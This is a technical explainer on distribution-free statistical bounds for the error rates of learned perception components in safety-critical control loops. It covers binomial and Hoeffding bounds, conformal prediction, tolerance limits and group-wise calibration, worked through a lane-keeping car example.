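# Distribution-free bounds on the failure of learned perception in safety-critical control

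## A learned sensor inside a control loop

Many cars, drones and robots navigate with a camera or with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. A neural network estimates a few quantities from each image or scan, such as the vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane, and a controller uses them to compute the steering. Control theory can prove such a machine safe if its sensor errors stay within a known limit, but a neural network comes with no such limit. A distribution-free bound provides a statistical limit on how often the network errs, or by how much, computed from a sample of its errors. The bound holds for any error distribution, provided the samples arise in the assumed way. Combined with the control proof, it gives the whole system a stated probability of staying safe. The main use is in safety-critical systems, where a wrong action can injure people or wreck the machine.

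### From one state to the next

At any moment the machine has a true state x, a short list of numbers such as position, heading and speed. The camera turns that state, along with the surrounding light, weather and traffic, into an image. The perception component, which is the learned model, turns the image into an output

y = g(x) + v.

Here g(x) is the true value of the quantities that the controller uses, and v is the perception error, the difference between what the perception component reports and that true value. The controller h then computes an action u = h(y), and the machine moves to its next state

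x' = f(x, u),

where the function f, the dynamics, describes how the machine responds to an action. The new state produces a new image and the cycle repeats. A run is one complete operation of the system, from a starting state over T time steps.

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, treated the network as an ordinary sensor with an unusual kind of noise. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, use the same equations and explain that they remove the image from the safety argument, which then requires no information about the camera or the network except a bound on the noise v.

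The error v in the equation for y need not be small, average zero or be independent from one step to the next. Dean and colleagues did not expect it to be normally distributed, so they set aside the standard controller design that is optimal for such noise. The error also depends on where the machine is. In the racing-car simulations of Geng and colleagues, most of the error occurred near a corner of the track. Because v affects the action, it also affects the next state, and therefore the next image and the next v.

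### Why the dynamics have a model and the camera does not

Mechanics lets an engineer write f compactly. Geng and colleagues describe a one-tenth-scale racing car with four equations, two for position and one each for speed and heading, using five constants measured in earlier work. The model leaves out tyre slip, but an engineer can estimate what is missing and add it as a bounded disturbance.

No comparable formula links the state to the image. Even in Mountain Car, a toy problem in which a cartoon car climbs a hill, each image in the same study has 240,000 pixels. On a real road, the pixels also depend on shadows, worn paint, rain on the lens and the colour of the lorry ahead. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) treat the environment as a second input to perception and rely on experts to name the most important factors, which implies that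 nobody can list them all.

Reflective surfaces can make a LiDAR model inaccurate, even though LiDAR ought to be easier to model because a scan is only a list of distances that geometry predicts. *Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) modelled a LiDAR sensor with 21 readings this way. The model was fairly accurate until a ray struck a reflective surface, which made the scan look as if there were no obstacle in that direction. The team covered most of the reflective surfaces in the hallway and drove the car, then uncovered them and drove again, and saw more crashes. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) shows scans from that car beside the modelled scan for the same position, and the real scans have gaps where there is wall.

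There are two ways to keep the image in the proof, and neither removes the difficulty. One is to train a second network to generate images from states and verify the whole chain. Geng and colleagues object that this scales badly and that the generated images may not represent the real ones. The other is to analyse the perception network directly. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) computed how far the output of a small network can move when every pixel changes by at most 0.01. The network told odd from even handwritten digits, with outputs near 1 and 0, and for the worst of 100 test images the computed limits were −0.25 and 0.29. These limits are already wide, and they cover only the network's sensitivity to pixel changes, because the method assumes that its output on the undisturbed image is exactly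 right.

### Why average accuracy says little about safety

Developers usually judge a network by its average score on a set of labelled images. Suppose one network errs by 0.08 m on every image, while another errs by 0.05 m on 99 images out of 100 and by 3.05 m on the last. Both have an average error of 0.08 m, but the second network's 3.05 m error is large enough to put the car in the wrong lane.

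Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well prediction error on recorded driving predicts driving performance. They trained 45 networks to predict a steering angle from an image, scored each on recorded driving, and then let each one drive in a simulated town. Among the better-scoring half, the correlation between mean squared error and the rate of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two networks had similar average errors, yet one crashed in every trial, typically by turning at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other finished most of its trips. The timing of errors offers a partial explanation, since errors that fluctuate at random make the car wobble, whereas a steady bias to one side drives it off the road. The same mechanism applies to a separate perception component, but the exact figures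 do not, because these networks output the steering itself instead of an estimate of the state.

An average also ignores which errors the controller can tolerate. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that the usual detection scores penalize missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane as heavily as missing a car 10 m straight ahead. When they scored errors on two public driving datasets by the braking or swerving each would require, 65% to 93% fell below their thresholds for a critical error. A detector can also score well despite a critical miss. In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a car approaches an intersection and the detector misses the one vehicle on a collision course, yet the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

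Prediction models show the same pattern. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) compares 55 world models, which predict the outcome of actions for a planner. Planning success had a correlation of −0.25 with total prediction error and −0.84 with error weighted by its relevance to the decision. Two of the models had almost the same total error (0.151 and 0.152), but the planner succeeded 97% of the time with the model whose errors were irrelevant to the decision and 37% of the time with the other.

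### Dividing the work between statistics and proof

The approach uses statistics for the perception component and control theory for the rest of the loop. From labelled examples of the perception component's errors, it computes an error bound η, which the perception error exceeds with at most a stated probability. From the known functions f and h, it derives an error tolerance η*, the largest perception error for which the controller can be proved to keep the machine safe. If η is no larger than η*, the probability that the system becomes unsafe is also at most the stated probability. A later section gives the full argument.

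Proofs of tolerance use two kinds of set. A reachable set contains every state that the system can reach under the assumed disturbances and errors. If it contains no unsafe state, the system stays safe while the assumptions hold. An invariant set is one that the controlled system never leaves once inside it, so a system that starts in a safe invariant set stays safe for any number of steps. Wang and colleagues consider an electric motor whose speed and current must both stay between −0.5 and 0.5. For one controller, the reachable sets stayed within those limits when the estimation error was at most 0.05 and crossed them when it was 0.1 or more, so the tolerance that this method can prove lies between those two values. Another controller, stable by the usual textbook test, failed the check at 0.05. A failed check leaves safety unproven, but the motor may still be safe, because computed reachable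 sets include states that never occur.

Miao and colleagues studied 45 simulated driving scenarios, some in rain or fog, that perception errors had made unsafe. They learned from data which true states could have produced each network output, and had the controller act as if the riskiest of those states were the true one. This restored safety in 33 scenarios. They attribute the other 12 failures to places where the learned set did not fully cover the real errors. Their method does not give the probability of such a gap, which a distribution-free bound is meant to provide.

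### Samples, quantiles and two probabilities

The statistical bound is computed from calibration data, which are labelled samples kept out of training. N is the number of independent samples in the calibration data.

Samples are independent if knowing some of them gives no information about the others, as with rolls of a die. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires that the joint distribution stay the same when the samples are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, and so do images drawn without replacement from a shuffled archive, although each draw slightly changes what remains. Consecutive video frames do not satisfy it, because each frame resembles its neighbours and shuffling destroys that resemblance.

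For this reason, the natural sample is often a whole run. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) starts every test run from a random state with random disturbances, which makes the runs independent and therefore exchangeable, however strongly the steps within each run depend on each other. Counting each run as one sample makes N much smaller. For Mountain Car, Geng and colleagues computed their bounds from 1,500 runs of 90 steps each, so N is 1,500 even though the runs contain about 135,000 images.

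A quantile is a cut-off in a ranked list. If 99% of a network's errors are at most 0.3 m, then 0.3 m is a 0.99-quantile, and the errors above it form the tail. Safety depends on the tail, which has little effect on the average error. Conformal prediction, the main tool for bounding the size of errors, ranks the errors on a calibration set and uses one of them as the bound for the error on the next exchangeable sample.

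A bound comes with two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The failure probability ε is the chance that a new run, or a new image where stated, violates the requirement. With ε = 0.01 for runs, about 10 trips in 1,000 may leave the lane. The other probability, δ, is the chance that unrepresentative calibration data make the bound wrong. For example, if a network fails on 1% of images and many teams each test it on 100 images drawn at random, about 37% of the teams (0.99 to the power of 100) will see no failures. A method with δ = 0.05 produces a wrong bound for at most 5% of the teams that use it, and 1 − δ is its confidence. Collecting more calibration data can reduce δ, but it does not make the network fail less often.

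Usage varies across the literature. Geng and colleagues use "confidence" to mean 1 − ε in this notation. They state no separate δ because their single probability accounts for the randomness in both the calibration draw and the new run.

All of this assumes that the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration data. A change to the controller can break that assumption by taking the machine to different states (closed-loop shift). Changed weather or a worn sensor can also break it, by changing the perception errors made in the same state (deployment shift).

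### The lane-keeping example

One small system is enough to try out each method. Let x be a vehicle's lateral offset in metres, zero in the middle of the lane and positive to the left. At each time step

x' = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.2,

where w stands for disturbances such as wind or a sloping road. A camera and a network report y = x + v, and the controller applies u = −0.5y, which moves the car back by half the reported offset. Safety means |x| ≤ 1.0 at every step of the run. If the car is at 0.4 m and the network reports 0.6 m, then v = 0.2, the controller moves the car 0.3 m to the right, and the next offset lies between −0.1 m and 0.3 m.

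Three different events go by the name of failure in such a system:

- **A failure of one image** is an error above some limit set for the network alone. If the specification allows 0.1 m, the image just described is a failure, although the car ended up nearer the middle.
- **An error beyond the tolerance** is one with |v| > η*, which the safety proof no longer covers.
- **An unsafe run** is one in which |x| exceeds 1.0 at some step.

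An error beyond the tolerance does not always make the run unsafe. Suppose v = −1.5, so that the report places the car 1.5 m too far to the right. If the car is in the middle of the lane, the controller moves it 0.75 m to the left, and even the worst disturbance leaves it at 0.95 m, which is still safe. If the car is at the left edge, x = 1.0, the same error makes the controller move it another 0.25 m to the left, and no permitted disturbance can keep it in the lane. With the opposite error, v = 1.5, the car at the left edge moves back across the middle and stays safe. However, a run that starts from a state that the proof covers can become unsafe only if at least one of its errors exceeds the tolerance.

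The error rate per run also differs from the rate per image. If one image in 1,000 has an error beyond the tolerance and a run has 500 images, a run contains 0.5 such errors on average, so a rate that looks small per image can be very large per run.

The first problem for the lane-keeping car is to find how large a perception error the controller can tolerate. The second is to find how many labelled samples, and of what kind, would justify the claim that the car stays within 1.0 m of the middle of the lane throughout a new run of T steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

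## Bounding how often perception fails, from counted failures

The number of samples needed for the lane-keeping car is easiest to work out when each sample either passes or fails. Suppose the engineers finish training the network and define a failure as a perception error of more than 0.3 m in either direction. They then collect N = 1,000 labelled images, each from a random moment of a different drive, and count K failures. The fraction K/N estimates the failure probability ε, but it is too low if the sample happens to contain unusually few failures. The engineers therefore want an upper bound U, computed from K, such that ε ≤ U with confidence 1 − δ.

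The trials must be independent and come from the same distribution as the images the car will process in use. The engineers must also fix the network and the definition of failure before they see the results. How they trained the network does not matter. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* that even the training data may come from a different distribution.

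Counting failures ignores the size of each error, but it has the advantage that every outcome is either 0 or 1. An error in metres may have no upper limit. Bates and colleagues prove that without such a limit, a method that bounds the average correctly for every distribution must return infinity with probability at least 1 − δ. The next section bounds the size of errors by ranking them instead of averaging them.

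### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed failure rate falls short of the true one by x or more:

P(K/N ≤ ε − x) ≤ exp(−2Nx²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for x gives the bound

U = K/N + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin after the plus sign is 3.9 percentage points, so the bound is 3.9% with zero failures and 4.2% with three.

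The proof starts from the fact that, for any s > 0, K ≤ N(ε − x) exactly when exp(−sK) ≥ exp(−sN(ε − x)). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given positive level is at most its average divided by that level. Because the trials are independent, the average of exp(−sK) is (1 − ε + ε·exp(−s)) to the power N. Hoeffding showed that each of these N factors is at most exp(−sε + s²/8). The probability that K ≤ N(ε − x) is therefore at most exp(−sNx + Ns²/8). This bound is smallest at s = 4x, where it equals exp(−2Nx²).

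The term s²/8 makes Hoeffding's bound loose for rare failures. A pass-or-fail outcome with failure rate ε has variance ε(1 − ε), which is largest, at 1/4, when passing and failing are equally likely. The 1/8 is half of that maximum, so Hoeffding's margin is the same at every failure rate, although at a rate of 0.3% the variance is about 84 times smaller than 1/4.

If the true failure rate were 4.2%, a test of 1,000 images would contain 42 failures on average, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be less than one in a trillion. A 95% confidence bound only has to rule out failure rates at which three or fewer failures would be less than 5% likely, so it can be much lower than 4.2%.

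### The exact binomial bound and the zero-failure rule

The number of failures in N independent trials has a binomial distribution, so the engineers can calculate the chance of K or fewer failures for any value of ε. This chance falls as ε rises. The exact bound U is the value of ε at which it equals δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to K) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of N. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, introduced this construction and printed charts for it. Software now finds U as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters K + 1 and N − K. For three failures in 1,000, U is 0.77%, less than a fifth of Hoeffding's figure.

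The bound is too low only when K is so small that the probability of K or fewer failures is below δ. The counts that give a wrong bound therefore have a combined probability below δ, as the stated confidence requires.

With zero failures, only the first term of the sum remains. Solving (1 − ε)ᴺ = δ gives the zero-failure rule, which holds with confidence 1 − δ:

ε ≤ 1 − δ^(1/N).

When N is large, the right-hand side is close to ln(1/δ)/N. Since ln 20 is about 3, the bound at 95% confidence is about 3/N, or 0.30% for 1,000 trials. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked before interpreting a count of zero. A count of camera failures needs the same caution, because labels that are wrong by 0.3 m can hide a failure.

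The rule also gives the number of trials a test needs. Showing that ε is at most 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is at most 0.1% takes 2,995. Hoeffding's inequality would require 14,979 and about 1.5 million trials, respectively, because the number it requires grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Even the zero-failure rule would require about three billion trials to show a rate of at most one in a billion, a problem discussed in a later section.

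"Exact" means that the method uses the true binomial distribution, although the actual confidence is usually higher than the stated level. In the example with N = 1,000, the method never returns a bound below 0.299%, so the bound always holds for a network whose true failure rate is lower than that. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes this as a trade-off and notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals anyway.

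Approximate intervals are narrower than exact ones, but they can miss the true probability more often than their stated confidence level allows. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, rejected the popular Wilson interval for this reason, as it is least reliable for probabilities near 0 or 1. The usual normal approximation is worse because it estimates the spread from the data. With zero observed failures, it gives an upper bound of zero, which is wrong for any network that ever fails.

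Published bounds can also differ because some are two-sided. Scarbro and Mangal need both a lower and an upper limit, so they allow δ/2 for each. For three failures in 1,000, this raises the upper limit from 0.77% to 0.87%.

### Bounds that use the variance

Hoeffding also proved a tighter inequality, which keeps the exact factor from the proof above instead of replacing it with exp(−sε + s²/8). It gives a bound of 0.94% for three failures and matches the zero-failure rule when there are none. The empirical Bernstein bound estimates the variance from the sample. It adds a margin that shrinks as the estimated variance falls, plus a second term, proportional to 1/N, to cover the chance that the estimate is too low. In a sample of 1,000, the second term alone is 0.86 percentage points.

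| Upper bound on ε for N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 | No failures | Three failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, simple form | 3.87% | 4.17% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.86% | 1.63% |
| Hoeffding, tighter form | 0.30% | 0.94% |
| Exact binomial | 0.30% | 0.77% |

Bates and colleagues present the simple form only as an illustration and recommend the exact bound whenever the outcome is pass or fail, but the simple form is still in use. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw 2,000 independent starting states and check by computer whether the vehicle stays safe from each one. Their two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, with δ = 0.05, subtracts 3.0 percentage points from the fraction that pass. If every state passed, it would therefore guarantee only 97.0% safety, whereas the zero-failure rule would guarantee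 99.85%. The published guarantees are valid, but much weaker than the data allow when few states fail.

The binomial formula does not apply when each trial has a score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of an obstacle's pixels that the network missed. Bates and colleagues instead recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is based on a betting game. To test a candidate value R for the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the scores will be lower than R. Each score L multiplies the gambler's money by 1 − ν(L − R), where the stake ν lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier scores. If R is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The bound is the smallest R at which the gambler's money exceeds 1/δ at some point. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, this bound was the tightest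 for every non-binary distribution they tried.

They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that about 10,000 samples are enough to bring the bound within 10% of the true value when the risk is 0.1%. This is too optimistic for pass-or-fail trials. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, 10,000 trials produce ten failures on average, and after ten failures the exact bound is 0.154% even at 90% confidence.

### Why video frames are not separate trials

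A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 1,000 images in just over half a minute, all on the same road and in the same light. Suppose a network fails on every image when low sun shines into the lens and never fails otherwise. If all drives are equally long and 10% of them are into low sun, the network fails on 10% of images. A team that records 3,000 frames on one random drive has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The zero-failure rule with N = 3,000 would then give a bound of 0.10%, so the team's "95% confidence" bound would be wrong in 90% of such tests. Because the team sampled only one drive, the correct value is N = 1, which gives ε ≤ 95%. That bound is valid but too loose to be useful.

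Frames from one drive are usually less alike than that. Survey statisticians describe the intermediate cases with an effective number of trials. For n drives with m frames each, it is

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same drive. This is the number of independent images that would estimate the failure rate with the same variance. With 20 drives of 500 frames each, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces 10,000 frames to an effective 196, and a correlation of 1 reduces them to 20.

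The effective number is useful for planning, but putting it into the binomial formula does not give a guarantee, because the team has to estimate ρ and a test with no failures contains no information about it. A guarantee has to count drives instead. The team can draw one random frame from each drive, which bounds the failure rate per image. It can count a drive as failed if any of its frames fails, which bounds the rate per run. It can also score each drive by the fraction of its frames that fail and apply the betting bound to these scores, which uses every frame while N remains the number of drives.

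If none of Geng and colleagues' 1,500 Mountain Car runs had contained a failure, the zero-failure rule would bound the failure rate at 0.20% per run. Treating their 135,000 images as independent would give a bound of 0.0022% per image, which is 90 times smaller, but the data do not support it.

Whole drives can also share a cause of failure. If a team records all its drives in one dry week, it learns little about how often perception fails in rain, however many drives it records. The team would have to spread its drives at random over the period and the places in which the car will operate.

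### Choosing the network after seeing the results

Suppose a team has 50 networks, each with a true failure rate of 0.4%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. Each network has a 1.8% chance of passing without a failure. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 60%. If the team then picks that network and applies the zero-failure rule, it gets a bound of 0.30%, which is below the true rate. This error will occur in about 60% of such tests instead of the permitted 5%. The rule is correct for a network chosen before the test, but the team chose this one because it had no failures.

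One repair is to choose a network using the first 1,000 images, then test it on a fresh sample of 1,000 and compute the bound from that sample alone. If the chosen network has no failures on the second sample, the bound of 0.30% is valid. But if it fails and the engineers study the failures, retrain the network and test it on the same images again, the sample is no longer fresh.

The other repair is to correct for the number of candidates, m. The chance that at least one of m bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the team computes each bound with δ/m in place of δ. This Bonferroni correction is valid even when the candidates' failures are related. For 50 candidates and zero failures in 1,000 trials, it raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.69%. The bound grows slowly with m, reaching 0.99% for 1,000 candidates.

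Which method is better depends on m, the number of candidate networks. With 2,000 images, testing all 50 networks on every image and correcting for the multiple tests bounds the failure rate of a network with no observed failures at 0.34%. Splitting the images in half gives 0.30%. At 95% confidence and with no failures, the correction gives a tighter bound than the split only when there are fewer than 20 candidates.

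*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns the correction into a general procedure. The team sets a target failure rate and lists the m candidates before looking at the calibration data. For each candidate it computes a p-value, which is the largest probability, over all true failure rates above the target, of a result at least as good as the one observed. Candidates with a p-value of at most δ/m pass. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that passes meets the target, so the team may choose any of them, even after comparing their other qualities on the same data.

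For a target of 1% and 1,000 trials, a single candidate passes with up to four failures, but when there are 50 candidates, each may have at most one. The choice of p-value also matters. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) presents the procedure with a p-value from Hoeffding's inequality, but in this example that p-value is 0.82 even for a network with no failures, so no candidate could pass.

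Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a way to avoid dividing δ. Before seeing the data, the team puts the candidates in order, for example from the most cautious setting to the least. It then tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first that fails. A bad candidate can be accepted only if the first bad one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. However, a poor order can end the search before it reaches a good candidate.

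### Choosing the failure threshold after seeing the results

The 0.3 m limit that defines a failure can cause the same problem if a team tries many limits on the test data and reports the limit and bound that look best together. The exact bound holds with 95% confidence for each limit separately, but not for the pair selected this way, so the team again has to correct for the number of limits it tried.

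Bates and colleagues prove an important exception for risk-controlling prediction sets, a method that widens a network's prediction until its failure rate meets a target. Raising the error limit can only make failures rarer. If the team fixes the target failure rate in advance, it may therefore use the data, without correction, to find the smallest limit such that the bound is below the target there and at every larger limit. The chosen limit can be too small only if the bound came out too low at the limit where the true failure rate equals the target, and the chance of that is at most δ.

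The exception does not cover a setting that can raise the failure rate as well as lower it. An example is a confidence threshold below which the network discards readings, when the team counts failures only among those it keeps. Raising the threshold can discard a larger share of the good readings than of the bad ones, so each threshold is a separate candidate and *Learn then Test* applies.

For the lane-keeping car, a target failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence allows four failures in 1,000 images, so the team can take the fifth-largest error as its limit. If that error is 0.35 m, the statistical claim is valid, but it helps only if the controller can tolerate an error that large.

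## Bounding how large the error gets, from ranked errors

For a target of 1%, the lane-keeping team could use the fifth-largest of its 1,000 errors as a limit. Conformal prediction uses the tenth-largest for the same target. This smaller limit is easier for a controller to tolerate, but its guarantee is weaker. The fifth-largest error meets the target with 95% confidence, whereas the tenth-largest meets it only on average over the calibration sets the team might have drawn.

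### The rank of a new error

Let R₁ to R_N be the magnitudes of the calibration errors in metres, and let R be the magnitude of the error on a new image. Suppose these N + 1 errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, and that no two are equal. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1. With four calibration errors, for example, the new one is the largest of the five with probability 1/5, whatever the error distribution.

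Now let η be the k-th smallest calibration error. The new error is at most η exactly when its rank among all N + 1 errors is at most k, which has probability k/(N + 1). The smallest k that makes this probability at least 1 − ε is

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With this choice, P(R ≤ η) ≥ 1 − ε. Ties between errors do no harm, since Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that they can only raise the probability. For N = 1,000 and ε = 1%, k is 991, so η is the tenth-largest error and a new error exceeds it with probability 10/1,001.

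The "+ 1" matters most in small samples. With 100 errors, the conformal formula gives the 100th smallest as the 99% limit. The 99th smallest would be too low, because a new error would exceed it with probability 2/101, almost twice the 1% target.

When N is below 1/ε − 1, the formula gives k = N + 1. No calibration error has that rank, so η is infinite. A finite η therefore requires at least 99 calibration errors for a target of 1%, and at least 999 for a target of 0.1%. With fewer, the new error would exceed every calibration error with a probability above ε, so even the largest calibration error would be too small a bound.

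The argument uses only one number per sample, which the team can choose. If the perception component outputs several quantities, the number can be the largest of their errors. The team can also train a second model to estimate the network's uncertainty on each image, divide each error by that estimate, and rank the resulting ratios. Multiplying the ratio at the chosen rank by the estimate for a new image gives a bound that is wider on difficult images. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) mentions this variant. A poor uncertainty model makes the bounds wide but does not invalidate them, provided the team did not fit it to the calibration data.

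### One calibration set for every new image

The probability in P(R ≤ η) ≥ 1 − ε covers the draw of both the calibration data and the new image. In practice a team collects one calibration set, computes η once and installs it in every car. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024), which calibrates an obstacle detector for a walking robot, points out that a guarantee averaged over both draws strictly requires fresh calibration data for each new test. Once the team has fixed η, new errors exceed it at a single unknown rate, which may be above ε.

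If the samples are independent, this rate varies from one calibration set to another according to a known distribution. Let F(r) be the probability that a new error is at most r, and suppose F is continuous. Then F(R₁) to F(R_N) are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage of η is F(η), the k-th smallest of these N numbers, so it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives this proof.

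The mean of the Beta distribution is k/(N + 1), the probability derived above. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the conformal guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail determines how often an unfavourable calibration set occurs. For N = 1,000 and ε = 1%, coverage follows Beta(991, 10). The true exceedance rate averages 1.0%, but is above 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and above about 1.6% for 5% of them.

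*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration samples for most purposes. In its example, the target miscoverage rate is 10% and the true rate typically falls between 8% and 12%. At a target of 1%, the same number of samples leaves much more uncertainty relative to the target.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows the variation on a spam filter. Vovk calibrated the filter on 999 messages with a target error rate of 5%, tested it on 1,000 others, and repeated this for eight random splits of the data. The observed error rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. Part of that spread comes from the test messages, which are also a finite sample.

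### Tolerance limits

A team that wants confidence in its own calibration set has to use a higher rank. The true exceedance rate of the k-th smallest error is above ε only if at most N − k calibration errors lie above the true (1 − ε)-quantile. The number of errors above that quantile has a binomial distribution, so the team needs a k for which

P(at most N − k failures in N trials with failure rate ε) ≤ δ.

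This is the exact binomial bound of the previous section, solved for the rank instead of the failure rate. The team used it to choose the fifth-largest of its 1,000 errors. Statisticians call such a value a tolerance limit, and Vovk traces the idea to a 1941 paper by Samuel Wilks. Later work removed the requirement that F be continuous.

The simplest tolerance limit is the largest error in the sample. By the zero-failure rule, the largest of 299 errors bounds the 99% quantile with 95% confidence.

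| N (target ε = 1%) | Error that conformal prediction uses | True exceedance rate for the worst 5% of calibration sets | Error that the 95% tolerance limit uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Largest | Above 3.0% | None (infinite bound) |
| 299 | Third-largest | Above 2.1% | Largest |
| 1,000 | Tenth-largest | Above 1.6% | Fifth-largest |
| 10,000 | 100th-largest | Above 1.2% | 84th-largest |

Dixit and colleagues use the stricter version. For each room in their calibration set, they find how far the detector's boxes must grow to enclose every obstacle. They want a bound that holds in 85% of new rooms, with 99% confidence in the calibration set. With 400 rooms, conformal prediction would use the 60th-largest of these enlargements, whereas their rule uses the 44th-largest. The extra confidence raises the bound by the difference between the two, which can be large if the biggest errors are far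 apart.

### Average coverage and coverage in each condition

A tolerance limit removes the average over calibration sets, but it still averages over the images the car will meet. Suppose 95% of drives are by day and 5% at night. If the error exceeds η on 0.2% of daytime images and 16.2% of night images, the overall rate is 1.0%, so a 1% guarantee holds. But a passenger who travels only at night faces a rate about 16 times higher than the guaranteed one. If 1% of an aircraft's landings are on one runway, its perception component could fail on every approach to that runway and still meet a 1% target.

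Vovk, following Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage of at least 1 − ε for every individual image under all distributions. Any method with this guarantee must return an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − ε at almost every image that does not recur exactly, and camera images practically never recur.

The proof is by contradiction. If the method returned a finite interval with probability greater than ε on some set of images, we could choose a part of that set so rare that the calibration data almost certainly contain none of it. We could then change the distribution of the true offset for those rare images only, spreading it over an enormous range. The calibration data would almost certainly stay the same, so the method would return the same finite intervals. These would nearly always miss the true offset, so the method would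 fail on the rare images with probability greater than ε. This contradicts the guarantee, which must hold for every distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for bounds on the mean or median at each input.

Barber and colleagues examined a weaker requirement, that coverage be at least 1 − ε in every group that makes up at least a share s of all images. A crude way to meet it is to keep the overall failure rate at or below εs. The rate within such a group is then at most ε, even if every failure occurs there. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% in every group with a share of 10% or more, the team would set an overall target of 0.1%. It would then need at least 999 calibration errors instead of 99, and its bound would come from much further out in the tail. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free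 method can meet the requirement with intervals that are essentially narrower on average.

Assumptions about the errors can get around these results. Dean and colleagues assume that the perception error changes by at most S for each unit of distance from a state in the training data. The error at a nearby state is then at most the error at the training state plus S times the distance between them, so each state has its own bound. However, engineers have to estimate S by sampling densely around the training states, and a reflection that appears only at one angle could violate the assumption between two samples.

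### Calibration by group

The proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every possible group, but the team can still get guarantees for a short list of groups fixed in advance. For example, the team can sort the calibration errors into day and night and compute a separate η for each. The rank argument then applies within each group, because a new night error is exchangeable with the night errors in the calibration set.

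For example, when Vovk calibrated a spam filter on all messages together, with a target error rate of 5%, the average error rate was 3.6% for genuine email and 9.1% for spam. When he calibrated the two classes separately, the rates were 5.10% and 5.15%.

Every group needs enough samples of its own. For a target of 1%, conformal prediction needs 99 errors per group and a 95% tolerance limit needs 299. If only 5% of drives are at night, the team would need a random sample of about 6,000 drives to get 299 night drives. It can avoid this by recording extra night drives, as long as it selects them at random from all night drives. To have 95% confidence that the bounds for four groups all hold, it can divide δ by four, which raises the requirement to 437 errors per group.

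The car must also identify which group it is in. A clock is enough to distinguish night from day, but a rain sensor may be wrong, which can lead the car to use the wrong bound. A team that cannot identify the group reliably can use the largest of the group bounds everywhere. Each group then has the required coverage, but the bound is wider than necessary in easy conditions.

Even within a group, the guarantee holds only on average. A bound for night driving may fail often on unlit roads if most night images come from lit ones. Splitting the groups further helps only if each smaller group still has enough samples.

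Groups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues compute a bound for each group and, for a new image, use the largest bound among the groups that contain it. They also show how rich the list of groups can be, measuring richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. If the groups are balls, each containing all inputs within some distance of a centre, the VC dimension is one more than the number of input coordinates. For balls of similar images with 240,000 pixels, as in Mountain Car, their result rules out any real improvement on the crude method until the team has about 120,000 samples. For balls of similar states with four coordinates, the VC dimension is 5, and a moderate sample can give useful bounds.

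This favours grouping by the machine's state instead of by the image. Geng and colleagues divide the state space into regions and compute a separate conformal bound for each. For their racing car, the large errors near the corner then no longer widen the bound on the rest of the track. The car's true state is not known while it is driving, but the safety proof computes which states it could be in and can apply the bound for each region it might occupy.

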